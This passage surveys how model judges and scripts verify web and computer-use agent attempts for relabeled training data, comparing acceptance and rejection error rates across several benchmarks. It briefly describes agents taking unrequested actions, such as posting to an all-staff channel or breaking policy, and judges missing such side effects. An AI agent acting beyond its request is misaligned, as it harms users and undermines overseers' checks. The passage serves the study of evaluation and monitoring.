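Most of the checking is for truth, which is also the easiest of the three criteria for a model to assess from the record. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relabels robot attempts, lets its checking model answer "unsure".

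Filters can check for more than this. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) uses a judge that answers whether the agent repeated steps without making progress, caused side effects and worked efficiently before deciding whether it succeeded. The newsletter would come up under the question about side effects. How much this helps depends on how well a model can identify them.

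### How often the judges are wrong

Benchmarks can often avoid model judges by using a script for each task, which might check a database record or the address of the final page. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 tasks and found that scripts agreed with people on 113, while a model judge agreed with people on 95. But *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of over 1,300 web attempts with expert verdicts, shows that scripts reject many valid attempts. And when a labeler invents a new task for every record, nobody has written a script for it, so a model or a person has to check the attempt.

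None of the 12 model judges in the *AgentRewardBench* comparison had a precision above 70 per cent, so at least three in ten of the attempts each one accepted were failures. In the same year, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebJudge, which agreed with people about 85 per cent of the time.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts from WebJudge, the older WebVoyager judge, and their own Universal Verifier with human verdicts on two sets of attempts.

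| Judge and model | Set 1: failures accepted | Set 1: successes rejected | Set 2: failures accepted | Set 2: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier was developed on the first set, so the second is the fairer test. On the second set, it still accepted far fewer failures than the other judges did. Running the older judges on a newer model made them stricter, but they also rejected more real successes. NNetNav's 35.2 per cent success rate on live websites came from the WebVoyager judge running on an earlier model, so some of those successes were probably failures.

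WebJudge agreed with people 85 per cent of the time in the original test but only 64 per cent on the second set, although both used tasks from the same benchmark. The second set had a different agent and different annotators, and people also disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. When Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts behind *AgentRewardBench* had called successful, they rejected 8. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) keeps the records fixed and shows that changing only the judge's decision rule can also change how two agents compare.

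#### Nearly the right request

A relabeling filter must detect labels that are close but wrong. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of closely related computer tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions within each pair, so each recording shows competent work on a slightly different task from the one in its new instruction.

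On the harder part of the test, GPT-5.5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 80.9 per cent. It accepted 10.0 per cent of the mismatched pairs and rejected 28.2 per cent of the correct ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole recording at once, accepted 38.5 per cent of the mismatched pairs and rejected only 6.2 per cent of the correct ones. When the researchers left out the instruction, Qwen classified 98.9 per cent of the full recordings as successful, as one would expect if every competent attempt succeeds at something.

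One advantage of relabeling over the robot judging described earlier is that the labeler writes each request to fit its record, so most labels are true before a judge checks them. When Ding removed AgentHER's confidence filter, only 15 per cent of the labels were invalid. If 85 of 100 labels are true and the judges make errors at the rates above, GPT-5.5 would accept about 61 true labels and 1.5 false ones, so 2.4 per cent of the accepted labels would be false. With Qwen, 6.8 per cent would be false.

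These calculations cover only whether the label is true, and side effects are harder to judge. In *AgentHorizon*, all the main judges identified side effects less reliably than any other type of mistake, although a judge got credit only if it both rejected the attempt and named the right type. In one case, the agent finished the requested project update but also posted to an all-staff channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the attempt and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

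Rosset and colleagues search each record separately for unrequested actions, because a checklist written from the task can't anticipate everything an agent might do. They ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and assume this user would forgive a rounded price but not an unwanted warranty. By that standard, the newsletter would probably count as a failure, though some users would hardly notice it.

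A judge told to look for bad conduct can also flag far too many acceptable cases. *PROBE* (2026) compared a model judge with people on 207 cases in which an agent might have broken a policy. People found violations in 42. The judge caught 38 of these, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases that people considered acceptable. A filter with that error rate would discard nearly three quarters of the good records.
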